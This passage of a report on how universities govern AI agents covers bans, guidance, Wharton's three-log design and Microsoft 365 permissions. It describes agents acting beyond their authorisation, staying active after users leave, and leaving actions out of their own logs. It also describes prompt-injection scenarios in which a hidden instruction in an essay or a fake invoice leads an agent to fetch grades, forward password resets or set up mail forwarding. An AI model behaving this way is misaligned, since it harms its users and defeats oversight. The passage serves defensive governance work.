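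None of these blocks stops an agent working in a browser where the professor has already logged in, because the agent doesn't need separate consent. A university that blocks connectors but ignores browsers may push people towards the kind of access it can see least.

### Advice at Stanford and Vermont

Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* recommends that, before starting, users work out what data an agent can read, what actions it can take, where its logs and outputs are stored and who can see them. It also recommends several limits, and the receipts job shows how far one person can apply them.

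The most useful safeguard is read-only access unless the agent really needs to write. An agent that can only read a professor's mail could still send the contents elsewhere if it had another tool that posts to websites. Stanford also addresses this risk by advising users to block email sending, calendar changes, financial tools and browsing tools that can post, unless the task needs them and someone has approved them.

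Stanford also recommends limited-scope folders and mailboxes, and separate service accounts "where feasible". These measures depend on what the vendor and the IT department offer. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector has no permission that covers only part of a mailbox, and a professor usually cannot create a service account herself.

The third measure is confirmation by a person, which Stanford wants before an agent sends a message, changes a permission, publishes something, deletes anything, deploys code or makes a purchase. The list leaves out ordinary reading, so the professor would not have to approve dozens of searches, a routine that would soon teach her to approve without looking. The software that carries out the tool calls has to enforce the confirmation, because an agent told in the prompt to "ask me first" may take an automated reply as a yes, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did.

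Stanford also suggests starting with small batches, which works well for catching consistent mistakes. If the agent has misunderstood "clean up the receipts" and moves every original to Deleted Items, the professor will see it after 20 messages instead of 2,000. But small batches often miss rare errors. If an agent goes wrong independently on 1% of messages, a batch of 20 has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one error. The professor could check all 20, find nothing wrong and let the agent process the next 2,000 messages, where it would make about 20 mistakes.

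The University of Vermont puts more weight on responsibility, treating whatever an agent does with a person's account as that person's own action. Its checklist asks users to consider what could go wrong and plan for it. Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* is firmer than Stanford's guide in places. It tells users not to allow unsupervised actions involving sensitive data, money or system changes, and not to let an agent bypass authentication or monitoring. Both Vermont pages are early releases that the university may change.

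Making the professor responsible gives her a reason to watch the agent, but she can't do that if all she sees is a summary at the end. Vermont acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that people who cannot maintain effective oversight consider whether an agent is the right tool. It has also begun to add technical controls, and has so far published guidance on managed settings for one product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Wharton goes further and considers user-level controls insufficient.

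Advice can cover the browser and terminal agents that a default block misses, and following it takes a careful researcher very little effort. But hardly anyone can tell whether people follow it. If a professor gives an agent write access and skips the trial batch, there is no failed request or banned program to alert the university.

### Policies and enforcement in the vendor surveys

Surveys of companies suggest that many organisations cannot enforce their written rules. Delinea, which sells identity security software, surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations with at least 500 employees that were using or piloting AI. Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026) reports that 99.7% of the leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may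 access. Only about 51% said their organisation checked access against the policy in real time, and 19% said it could detect in real time when an agent last went outside its intended scope.

Agents can also keep access they no longer need. In the same survey, 58% of the leaders said they had some way to end AI access automatically when a session closes, and 42% said many agent credentials stay active until an audit. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that in a separate Delinea study of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK, some respondents had found agents still running after the employees who deployed them had left. Universities will probably have the same problem, since doctoral students and visiting researchers leave every year. Vermont tells users to remove an agent's access when the task is complete, but students who have graduated are unlikely to remember to do this.

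Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. According to its *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 12.5% could consistently trace everything their agents did, from the first instruction to the outcome, and 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly. The company sells a product for detecting and responding to such behaviour, so it benefits if these numbers alarm buyers.

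Salt Security's page says that "50% of organizations have had an AI do something they did not authorize", and Campus Technology's headline says half of companies confirmed it. The underlying figure, 49.8%, combines people who had confirmed such an action with people who only suspected one. Delinea's figure of 87% for agents or tools that accessed more sensitive data than their task required also includes suspected cases.

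The surveys also disagree about how many respondents can stop an agent. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) on the Salt Security results reports that a further 56.1% could intervene manually within minutes, which brings the share able to stop an agent quickly to about 74%. TechTarget cites a figure of only 37% from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, for those able to stop an agent when something goes wrong. The two groups probably asked different questions of different people. A university should not use either figure to estimate its own ability to stop an agent.

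The gap between having a policy and checking it is more believable, because the same respondents answered both questions and had little reason to understate their own controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives some further support from a source that does not sell security software. But these are managers' opinions of their own organisations. In Delinea's finance study, 95% were confident that their access controls would pass an external audit, while 26% had seen the same audit findings in consecutive years.

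### The case against bans

TechTarget advises security chiefs to govern tools like OpenClaw instead of banning them outright, because employees are already trying them, with or without permission. A banned user may move to a personal account on a private laptop, where the university has no contract with the vendor and no logs. She may also stop asking the IT department for advice.

Evidence suggests that unapproved use of AI tools is common. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, and 54% of them had shared internal messages and emails with these tools. According to Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026), 53% of organisations regularly discover unapproved AI tools connecting to their systems. Okta sells login software, and both companies profit from concern about hidden use.

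Neither figure shows that bans cause the hidden use, because these results don't compare organisations that ban agents with similar ones that don't. People also ignore advice in private. If a Stanford researcher connects an unapproved agent to her mailbox from home, Stanford is no more likely to see it than Mid Sweden would be.

A ban also gives an IT department clear grounds to remove software it finds. Helsinki had detected OpenClaw on its managed devices by the time it published its notice on 28 May 2026, but it had received no reports of damage. Colorado State's instructions told people who had connected the program how to disconnect it, which they might never have looked into without a notice.

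The objection is much stronger where a ban leaves people with no permitted way to do the work. The Collegian describes Colorado State's own CSUGPT as a chatbot that keeps prompts and uploads inside the university's Microsoft cloud platform. It is a good place to paste a receipt, but a professor who needs to search a year of mail may still be tempted to use OpenClaw. A ban can also discourage reporting. If she uses OpenClaw anyway and finds a message in her sent folder that she did not write, she has to admit breaking the rule before anyone can help her. A university could reduce this problem by promising not to punish people who report promptly.

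Banning software that runs with a person's full access is reasonable when the university has no way to narrow that access. The ban is likely to work better if the university also offers a tested connector for common tasks and blocks other connectors by default. The written policy should also be easy to find. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives called their AI policies very clear, while 57% of knowledge workers found them unclear, hard to find or non-existent.

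### What the rules cost researchers

Researchers who study agents need to run software that other staff should avoid. According to Claw Times, Colorado State accepts requests for an exception through its IT help desk. Applicants must document the research purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the proposed safeguards and the intended duration of use. These requirements are sensible, and the stated duration gives the university a date to check that access has ended. But applicants propose their own safeguards, so the result depends on how well the help desk can judge them.

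Helsinki itself sets the conditions for using OpenClaw. A researcher needs permission from Sasu Tarkoma, dean of the Faculty of Science, who may grant it only for AI research. The researcher must then run OpenClaw in an isolated environment, using accounts created for the purpose with limited rights, and give it only open or synthetic data. Much of what Shapira and colleagues did could meet these conditions, since their agents had their own virtual computers and the Social Security number that Jarvis disclosed was fictional.

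Helsinki's condition on data rules out some useful research. To learn how often an agent makes mistakes with ordinary office mail, a university must test it on realistic mail, and invented messages may lack the confusing threads and half-finished requests that cause errors. The condition is still right for software as loosely controlled as OpenClaw. A university that wants to run a trial with real mail would do better to use an approved connector with read-only access and volunteers who know what is in their mailboxes.

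Georgia's guidelines offer no route to approval for a laboratory that builds its own agent on a vendor's programming interface or fine-tunes a model. The laboratory has to approach the IT office separately, and if that takes longer than the project can wait, it has a reason to use personal accounts.

Enforcement can affect researchers who never use an agent. The Boulder Faculty Assembly's *Secure Computing Academic Freedom Final Report*, a University of Colorado Boulder report on general computer security, objects to rules that require monitoring software on every computer. According to the report, the software records the websites people visit, their searches, the files they open and the programs they run, and sends these records to outside security firms. Such software could find a banned browser or a copy of OpenClaw within hours. It would also record what a historian reads and which sources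 a social scientist contacts online, so a university should decide who may search those records before it uses them to look for agents.

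## Wharton: access by data class and logs in three places

A university can control and record access at the systems that hold its data, instead of monitoring every laptop for unapproved agents. Wharton's guidelines set out a fairly complete design for doing so. An AI service would reach only certain classes of data, through a route built for agents, and each request would appear in three separate logs that staff could compare.

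Most of this design is still a proposal. The guidelines include draft policy wording and describe an agent route into Canvas, the teaching platform, as hypothetical. Wharton would rather see the University of Pennsylvania adopt the policy, because a business school cannot bind everyone who holds a PennKey, the university's single sign-on account. One technical control already in place is that Workday and some other sensitive systems make people log in again even during an active session.

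Penn also has general AI guidance, which advises against giving a tool moderate or high-risk data without a contract and a privacy review. It is unclear how binding this guidance is. Penn ISC, the central computing office, writes that its statement on generative AI "should not be viewed as a final policy", while Wagner's recommendations for Penn faculty call the same statement university-wide policy. The Annenberg School for Communication, another Penn school, tells its members not to enter moderate or high-risk data into a service without a contract unless someone has reviewed and authorised the use. Wharton prefers an even stricter reading, which would require reviews by its own security office and Penn's purchasing office even if the vendor promises not to train its models on the data.

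### Which services may reach which data

The guidelines sort AI services by the account a person uses, so ChatGPT could appear in any row of this table. A commercial account is one a person pays for or gets free. A protected account comes with a contract between Penn and the vendor. The third column covers moderate-risk data that identify people or fall under FERPA, the US law on student records.

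| AI service | Low risk | Moderate risk | Moderate risk, with personal or student records | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protected Penn account | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited* | Prohibited |
| Protected account that retains no data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

\* Depends on whether Penn must be able to delete a person's data on request while the service still holds it.

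The last two rows differ only in data retention. Suppose an adviser asks an agent to summarise a student's file, and the university later deletes the file. If the AI service stores conversations, the summary remains in the adviser's chat history, outside the control of the office that deleted the original. A service that keeps no copies avoids this. The footnote allows for an exception if laws such as the GDPR do not require deletion, but elsewhere in the guidelines Wharton recommends against giving student records to any service that stores chats.

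A no-retention setting covers only the AI service. If the agent also saves the summary to the adviser's laptop, that copy remains.

The table is hard to apply to a mailbox. A professor's mail contains messages from students, so her agent would need an account in the bottom row. But Wharton also doesn't want a failure anywhere in an agent's route to expose high-risk data by accident, and anyone can email her such data without asking. A strict reading would keep agents out of ordinary mailboxes, though an agent could be allowed to read a folder into which she had copied only her receipts.

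### A separate route for agents

Wharton's draft policy states that a PennKey session "is NOT an appropriate mechanism" for an agent to enter Penn's systems. A professor who lets an agent use her session cannot restrict it to the Canvas grade book or limit its access to ten minutes.

The proposed alternative is an MCP layer, a service that gives agents their own way to connect to Canvas or another system. The professor would log in to it with her PennKey, see what the agent would be allowed to do, and grant it part of her own access for a limited time. If she later lost her access to Canvas, the layer could withdraw the agent's too.

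She would also have to declare that the agent was running in an account managed by Penn. A careless or dishonest user could get past this check by giving the wrong answer. Wharton allows for that possibility and advises against offering agents any access to a system whose owner cannot accept the risk.

Some agents let the language model decide which actions need a person's consent. In its guidelines, Wharton considers this insufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk. A model that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it, so fixed rules in the MCP layer would be safer.

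Adding a new access route does not close the old one, however. A professor can still start an agent in her browser, where it can open Canvas as she does. Workday's second login helps because her earlier login does not let the agent in. It helps less if she logs in to Workday for her own purposes while the agent is working in the same browser.

Penn could also restrict student records to university-owned computers. Each computer would hold a digital certificate, which the system would check before the person's password, and security software could stop known agents from starting. Web firewalls are weaker because they mostly recognise agents by network address and the name a browser reports, and OpenClaw can use the professor's own browser and address. Wharton also points out that once a university lets an approved agent through a firewall, unapproved uses of the same agent can get through.

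### How three logs expose an unapproved agent

If an instructor asked an agent in a Penn-managed ChatGPT account which students had not submitted an essay in Canvas, the request would leave a record in three places.

| Log | What it should record |
|---|---|
| AI service | Who authorised the access, what they authorised and for how long, which system the agent contacted, whether the request succeeded |
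| MCP layer | Time, network address, the person's PennKey, target system, access granted, categories of data reached or processes started, whether the request succeeded |
| Destination system, here Canvas | Who authorised the access, what they authorised and for how long, which MCP agents took part, what action finally occurred |

All three logs would go to LogScale, a central store, where staff could look for requests that appear in one log but not another. The first three rows below come from Wharton's table. The fourth comes from the text of the guidelines, which doesn't give a value for the MCP layer.

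| AI service | MCP layer | Destination system | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Logged | Logged | Valid flow |
| Missing | Logged | Logged | Unapproved agent access |
| Missing | Missing | Logged | Unapproved agent access |
| Logged | – | Missing | Possible data leak, misconfiguration or policy violation |

In the first case, the instructor's agent took the approved route, but that does not prove it did what she asked. A student could hide instructions in an essay for AI agents to fetch the whole class's grades, and the resulting request would also appear in all three logs. Wharton expects linked logs to help staff find such instructions by comparing the original request with the access and the response. The category field in the MCP log would be valuable here because it would show that the agent had accessed grades when the request was about missing essays. If the logs recorded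 only "Canvas, read, success", staff would have no reason to look further.

In the second case, Canvas and the MCP layer both have entries, but Penn's ChatGPT account has none. The instructor may have connected her personal ChatGPT account and declared that it belonged to Penn. The MCP layer recorded her PennKey, so staff know whom to contact. They should first check that the AI service's log is up to date, because late log delivery from the vendor would leave the same gap.

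The third case is much harder to use. An agent in the instructor's browser leaves an entry only in Canvas, as does the instructor when she opens Canvas herself. If staff treated every unmatched entry as an agent's, they would flag almost every ordinary visit. The rule works for a connection that only software uses, because any request there should have a matching entry in the MCP log. For ordinary web pages, staff would first have to know which visits came from agents, and they can't determine that from the logs.

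In the fourth case, the agent might have fetched the list of students through the approved route and then posted it to an outside website. The AI service would record the second request, but no university system would. A logging fault at Canvas or a request that failed before reaching it could also explain the missing record. The AI service's log lists the system contacted and whether the request succeeded, which should help staff tell these causes apart. A successful request to an unknown website is far more urgent than a failed one to Canvas.

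Wharton wants staff to match entries across the logs but does not list a shared request number among the fields. An agent may make dozens of requests within minutes, perhaps while its user is using the same system, so matching by name and time could easily pair the wrong entries. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends attaching an identifier to each action and recording it in every log.

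### What makes a log complete

The agent's own log would not be enough, even if the university protected it against tampering. Zhao shows why with an invented case. A firm's agent keeps a signed log in which each entry contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. The log passes every check, but it lists only three of the four outside emails with attachments recorded by the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through.

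A signature protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal an entry that was never written. Zhao proves that no method of analyzing the log can solve this. Suppose the log shows two emails, both with approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on this log must give the same result. "Every email had approval" would be true in the first case and false in the second, so the only sound conclusion is that the log is not enough to decide.

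Proving that the agent broke the rule is easier than proving that it never did. If the gateway's log shows an email with no matching entry in a complete record of approvals, and the email can be traced to the agent, the agent broke the rule. To prove that it never broke the rule, an auditor needs a second record that covers every email and that the agent does not write. Zhao did not test the method on a running agent but cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, *Hearsay* (2026). They introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

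Another party also needs to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the chain's latest fingerprint from a known time. Whoever controls the log can delete an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, and the new chain will pass the same checks, but it will not match the checkpoint.

Wharton's design meets the first of these conditions for actions inside the university. Canvas writes its own record whether or not the AI service does. An agent's post to a public website might have no second record, since an agent that runs in a vendor's data centre does not use the campus network. Under the guidelines, all three logs also go to one store, LogScale, with no requirement for an outside checkpoint, so a person who could edit that store might be able to alter every record of an incident. The university could reduce this risk cheaply by sending a fingerprint of the store to its internal auditors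 every day.

Even two good records may not show who or what took an action. In Zhao's case, a person might have sent the fourth email from the account the agent was using, and the gateway's log did not show which program sent it. A university has the same problem wherever an agent acts under a professor's name. Wharton's three logs could not prove that no unapproved agent read Canvas in October, because an agent in a browser may look like an ordinary visitor, although one logged request to Canvas from an unapproved agent would be enough to disprove it.

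### Agents that look like students

Wharton knows of no fully reliable way to detect an agent running on a person's own device. It compares such an agent to a malicious insider, only some of whose actions are suspect. The problem is greatest with students, who usually work on their own computers and need Canvas for their courses. Wharton therefore expects that Canvas and similar systems will have to operate despite the possibility that such agents are using them.

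No major learning platform has a reliable way to tell students from agents acting for them, according to EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?* (2026). The article describes a tool called Einstein that offered to log in to Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers and submit homework for a student. Blackboard, which makes one of these platforms, says the same about its own product and its competitors'. As a vendor, it has an interest in lowering expectations, but Carleton University's *November Spotlight on AI in Teaching and Learning* also warned staff that they could neither detect nor technically block agent activity in Brightspace, the university's learning platform.

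Cheating is only part of the risk. A student's agent can also read classmates' discussion posts.

The best evidence that detection could improve comes from *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a controlled test in which seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the study. *FP-Agent* ran 1,000 trials for each agent and recorded technical details of the browser along with typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The browser details were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Behaviour was much more revealing. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page, or scrolled in sudden leaps.

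A classifier trained on these features detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one. This suggests that the agents available at the time of the test could be distinguished from people. But the classifier was trained on examples of the same seven agents, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect others. Wang and colleagues also warn that they covered a limited range of tasks and computers, and that future agents may behave more like humans.

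False alarms would be a serious problem on a real platform. Suppose agents account for 2% of 100,000 weekly sessions, and a detector catches 95% of agent sessions but wrongly flags 1% of student sessions. It would flag 1,900 agent sessions and 980 student sessions, so about a third of the flagged sessions would belong to students who had done the work themselves. These rates are invented, but they show why a single flag should not lead to punishment. Students who dictate text or navigate by keyboard might also trigger the detector more often, because they use the mouse and keyboard in unusual ways.

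Wharton regards analysing how visitors behave on a page as the most effective way to find agents that have got past other controls, but would reserve it for its most sensitive data because such analysis generally goes beyond what the school offers today. That limit seems sensible because a system that holds a small amount of sensitive data has fewer visitors to investigate, and staff could ask flagged visitors to log in again.

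Colleges have also asked platform makers for help. Foothill College in California drafted a request that Canvas detect and block software that simulates student actions. California Virtual Campus, the state's online course network, warned against the alternative of supervised or handwritten exams in *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), because they could put working adults and students with disabilities at a disadvantage. Such exams would also not stop an agent from reading other students' data between exams.

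### Staff who can read the logs, and what they would read

Linked logs reveal an unapproved agent only if somebody compares them. In the Canvas example, Wharton would need a team with access to the ChatGPT, MCP and Canvas logs and the authority to act on what it found. At many universities, different offices run these systems. The guidelines call for dashboards, response plans and assigned staff, and acknowledge that this work may limit how many systems Penn can open to agents. They let the university set the response time according to its tolerance for risk. A university with enough staff to monitor only two systems properly should connect only two, because nobody would read the logs from a third.

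The logs could also reveal a lot about the people who use agents. An employee might ask an agent to find every message about her pregnancy or her complaint against her head of department. The mail system would record a search, but the AI service could record the question in her own words, and staff looking for rogue agents could then read it.

Wharton is undecided about how much of this to keep. Ideally, it would like requests and results in comparable detail, to make attacks easier to find. Alternatively, it suggests logging enough to prove that a request and a result occurred and belonged together, with some way to get the specifics. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields needed to settle the question and restrict access and storage time. The university could likewise match times, accounts and systems for everyone, and open the text of a request only after a mismatch and with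 a second person's approval.

This compromise works least well for student records, where Wharton would allow only services that keep no data. After a suspicious request, the service may have no record of the conversation to review. If the university recorded every conversation itself, it would create the copies that the no-retention rule is meant to prevent. Logging only the categories of data the agent accessed, without their contents, would preserve some evidence and expose less private information. Investigators could often tell from such a log that something went wrong, but not whether the instructor or a hidden instruction caused it.

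### Who answers for the agent's actions

Wharton assumes that people are accountable for whatever an agent does on their behalf. It bases this partly on a sentence about "electronic agents" that it attributes to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law for US states to adopt. The quoted sentence actually comes from section 101(h) of U.S. Congress' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), or E-SIGN, a federal statute.

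The sentence also provides less support than Wharton needs. It prevents anyone from denying a contract or other record legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, "so long as" the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". So if a professor's agent books a hotel room, someone must first establish on other grounds that the booking is legally attributable to her. E-SIGN then stops her from escaping the contract merely because software made it.

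UETA gives Wharton more support. Pennsylvania adopted it in 1999, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Electronic Signature Policy* (2025). UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and attribute its actions to the person using it. One example is a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level.

That example resembles an agent carrying out a clear request but is a poor match for one following a stranger's hidden text. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws foresaw in 1999 that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly. The comments also let a person contest attribution with evidence of fraud or forgery, though whether prompt injection would count is an open question under this text.

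Both laws mainly concern transactions, such as a hotel booking. An agent that reads a colleague's file or deletes an email may not have made a transaction, and neither law settles who should be disciplined for that.

UETA also offers limited protection against mistakes. Section 10 covers an individual's own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, and the individual must report the error promptly. A professor who types ten nights instead of one on a hotel's automated website might qualify. If her own agent makes the mistake, the comments class it as a system error and leave it largely to the general law of mistake. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets UETA more broadly, as letting people avoid purchases by their agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error.

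A university can make people accountable through its own rules without relying on either statute, as the University of Vermont does. Vermont's rule also covers system accounts. For those, the university needs to name a responsible person, because only a person can answer questions or face discipline.

Responsibility should depend on what the person could control. Wharton accepts that it cannot reasonably expect even a trained user to choose the right controls across several systems, and that unapproved agents often turn legitimate users into bad actors without their knowledge. If a professor gives an agent her PennKey session after a clear warning, the university can hold her responsible for that choice. If she uses the approved route and the agent follows an instruction hidden in a student's essay, the university should bear most of the responsibility because it chose the route and its safeguards.

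## An agent in a Microsoft 365 mailbox and file store

Administrators make many of the safety decisions about the professor's receipts agent before it reads a message in Microsoft 365. They choose which permissions the agent can hold and whether it has its own identity. Those choices affect what the logs record and how quickly anyone can stop the agent. Some institutions refuse access. Faculty at Penn's law school, for example, cannot connect Claude, ChatGPT or any other outside agent to the school's Microsoft 365 mail and files, according to Wagner.

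### Permissions and consent

An access token's scope is the set of actions it permits and the data it covers. Microsoft has separate permissions for reading, changing and sending mail, so a university can grant one without the others. The table shows permissions an agent might hold while acting for the professor.

| Permission | Use in the receipts job | What a hidden instruction could do with it |
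|---|---|---|
| Mail.Read | Find the receipts | Read any message in her mailbox |
| Mail.ReadWrite | None | Change or delete messages |
| Mail.Send | None | Send mail in her name |
| MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | None | Create rules for her future mail |
| Files.ReadWrite.All | Save the list | Change any file she can edit, including files colleagues shared |
| Sites.Selected | Save the list | Reach only the sites an administrator has chosen |

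The job needs only Mail.Read and somewhere to save the list, but granting more is easy. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a test agent that could change and send mail, alter mailbox settings and read information about groups.

Suppose the professor's agent had the same permissions when it read the stranger's fake invoice. With Mail.Send, it could forward her password-reset emails. With MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, it could create an inbox rule that forwards her future mail to an outside address, unless the university blocks automatic forwarding. The rule would keep working after the university shut the agent down.

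Delegated access limits this harm to what the professor can reach. If an administrator at a university with 6,000 mailboxes granted Mail.Read to the application itself, that would expose all of them to the same instruction.

Application access can also be narrower than delegated access. Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, lets an administrator limit an application to chosen mailboxes. The professor could set up an inbox rule that copies messages from hotels and airlines to a separate mailbox, and the agent could read only that one. This comes much closer to least privilege than access to her whole mailbox. But the rule will miss receipts from senders it doesn't list. And if the administrator also grants the organisation-wide permission, the agent will be able to read every mailbox, because Exchange combines the two permissions.

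The university also has to decide who may consent. A user's consent covers her own data, while an administrator can consent for everyone. Graeber's log entry for the consent in his test contains the value AllPrincipals, which means the whole organisation. An investigator should check for this value before assuming that only one person is affected.

The Microsoft FAQ on agent identities also says that the usual workflow for requesting an administrator's consent "doesn't work correctly" for agents, and tells users to contact an administrator directly. A university that relies on this workflow for security reviews needs a separate request form for agents, or approvals will end up in private emails.

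Google Workspace differs from Microsoft 365 mainly in how it limits access to files and access across a whole organisation. Its drive.file permission restricts an application to files it created or that the user opened with it, so the professor could give the agent a single spreadsheet without an administrator's help. Google's nearest equivalent to organisation-wide application access is domain-wide delegation, which lets software act as any user in the organisation. An administrator can limit the software's permissions but, unlike in Exchange, cannot restrict it to a few mailboxes.

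### An identity separate from the professor's

Software that connects to Microsoft 365 normally has an app registration, which describes it, and a service principal, which is its entry in one organisation's directory. Microsoft designed service principals for programs that behave predictably. According to its documentation, as tracked by the website Entra Diff (2026), service principals used for agents lack a mandatory sponsor, audit entries that identify agents, and a lifecycle managed through a blueprint.

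A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent in Entra, Microsoft's directory and login service. A laboratory could create ten agents from one blueprint, each with its own identity, and disable one while the other nine kept working. But the agents' credentials are stored on the blueprint, and according to Microsoft, permissions granted to the blueprint pass to all its agents. If an administrator gives the blueprint the Mail.Send permission because one agent has to send reminders, all ten can send mail.

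Microsoft does not let agent identities hold certain dangerous permissions, such as one for changing any user's account, as Graeber notes. Agent identities also cannot join administrative units, which universities can use to give a department's IT staff control over that department's accounts. A department that wants control over its own agents has to use each agent's list of owners instead.

An agent's identity is most useful when the access token names both the agent and the person it acts for. South argues for this by comparing impersonation with delegation. Under impersonation, the token names only the professor, so the mail system cannot restrict or block the agent without doing the same to her. Under delegation, the token's *sub* field names the professor and its *act* or *azp* field names the agent. The university could then let her delete mail but forbid her agent to do so.

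An ordinary Microsoft token for delegated access also contains an application ID, but everyone who uses the same connector shares that ID, and it does not mark the application as an agent. A separate agent identity is therefore an improvement, but it still does not show what the professor asked for. If the agent follows a hidden instruction, the token identifies her as the person who gave the agent its authority.

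The argument is harder to apply when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the receipts agent asks a second agent to convert foreign currencies. The second agent should get access to the list but not to the mailbox, and the file system should be able to verify that the authority came from the professor. South describes two ways to narrow access at each step. The first agent can ask the login service for a more limited token, which makes revocation simpler but takes time. Or it can create the limited token without contacting the service, but then there is no clear way to pass a later revocation down the chain.

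### What education customers can use by December 2026

Microsoft Entra Agent ID is generally available to all Entra customers, so a university can already create agent identities, but some of the security features cost extra. In June 2026, Microsoft sold separate licences for features such as Conditional Access for agents, which can block an agent's sign-in under rules the university sets. By August, these features required Agent 365, according to Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026).

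Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month on its own, according to Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026). Under Microsoft's *Agent 365* licensing terms, it is available to faculty and students through the education programme. Universities have been able to add it to the A5 education licence since June 2026, according to Licensing School's *Entra Tenant Governance*. A university without A5 can instead buy the education versions of both Microsoft's Defender security suite and its Purview compliance suite. The A7 licence, launched on 1 October, is the education counterpart of Microsoft 365 E7, which includes Agent 365.

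At $15 per person per month, licences would cost $720,000 a year for 4,000 staff and $9,000 a year for a 50-person trial. A university needs licences only for people who use, own, sponsor or manage agents, so it can start with a small group. Education prices may differ, and Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft Shakes Up Its M365 Education Portfolio* that Microsoft will change its education licences and prices over the next couple of years.

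Several useful features are still in preview, so Microsoft may change them before general release. Rules for agents that are inactive or have no sponsor were in preview in August, according to Entra Diff. Agents with their own mailbox and file storage were in preview in May, according to 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ*.

On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from several other companies, including Google and OpenAI, would get Entra identities. This feature is also in preview, and its rollout is due to finish in December. The announcement lists Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents but not the Microsoft 365 connector that the professor uses, so a university should not assume that her agent will appear under its own name in January.

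Older agents may also stay outside Agent 365. TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques* reports that the research firm Gartner criticised the product in March because organisations could give an identity to agents created before registration became available only by recreating them. Gartner also noted that administrators had to act on alerts by hand. Microsoft has added features since then, but a university should still list its existing agents before paying for controls that may not cover them.

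### Recipients, amounts and types of record

Mail.Send lets an agent send mail, but the university cannot limit the permission to messages addressed to the finance office. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Whether an action should be allowed usually depends on details such as who will receive the email, what amount will be moved or what type of record will be read. A gateway that only allows or blocks a kind of request does not check these details.

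The proposed solution is to check each action before it happens. Before the receipts agent emails its list to someone, it sends the recipient and other details to a policy server over a connection that verifies the agent's identity. The server compares the details with the university's rules and checks whether anyone has switched the agent off. It returns a decision and records it in a signed log. If nobody has defined that type of action, the server refuses the request and adds the name of the action type to a review list for an administrator. The review list leaves out the contents of the request because nobody has yet decided which of them are sensitive.

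A rule that allows email only to the finance office would stop the agent from forwarding passwords to a stranger, but a hidden instruction could still make it change €90 to €900 in the list, because the agent is supposed to write amounts there.

The design also has a gap if the agent holds its own Microsoft token. The policy server sends its decision to the agent and relies on the agent to follow it, so an agent could access the mailbox without checking with the policy server first. A university could close this gap by keeping the token in a connector that acts only after the server approves.

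Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that each action takes longer, every agent needs an extra program to manage its credentials, and all agents stop if the policy server fails. The first agent also needs several times as much code as it would without the checks. The design also reduces privacy, because the server cannot check a recipient or a type of record without receiving that information, and a rule that blocks unknown actions does not limit how much it receives.

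There is little evidence yet of how well the approach works. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is developing the system, and have tried it in a small number of private pilots without measuring the results. They also report that a component meant to verify records checked nothing for fifty days while showing as ready. A university that installs such a system should regularly attempt a forbidden action to see whether the system blocks it.

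Oswal and Cadeddu consider simpler checks sufficient for agents that take a few predictable actions inside one organisation, provided no outsider will need proof of what the agent did. The receipts job fits this description fairly well, and withholding Mail.Send would protect it with almost no drawback. The full system makes more sense for a purchasing agent that must be able to spend money, but only on certain things.

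South proposes limits on budgets, data and the rate of requests, which software would enforce without asking the user each time. He also suggests that a user could approve an intention in plain language, such as booking travel for a conference, and AI could translate it into specific permissions. This would be easier for the professor than choosing from Microsoft's list, but a bad translation could give the agent access she didn't mean to allow, so she or an administrator would still need to see the resulting permissions.

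Exchange, which the university already has, can hold outgoing messages for approval based on their recipient or header, and Claude's connector adds a header to the emails it sends. A rule could therefore hold any message that has this header and is going to an outside address until a person approves it. The university would have to test this rule, and it would miss mail sent by an agent in the professor's browser, because that mail lacks the header.

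### One email in three logs

Graeber's test shows what Microsoft recorded when an agent with its own identity emailed an outside address on his behalf. The agent sent the message, with the subject "Here is your invoice", on 8 May 2026. Graeber staged the incident, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave.

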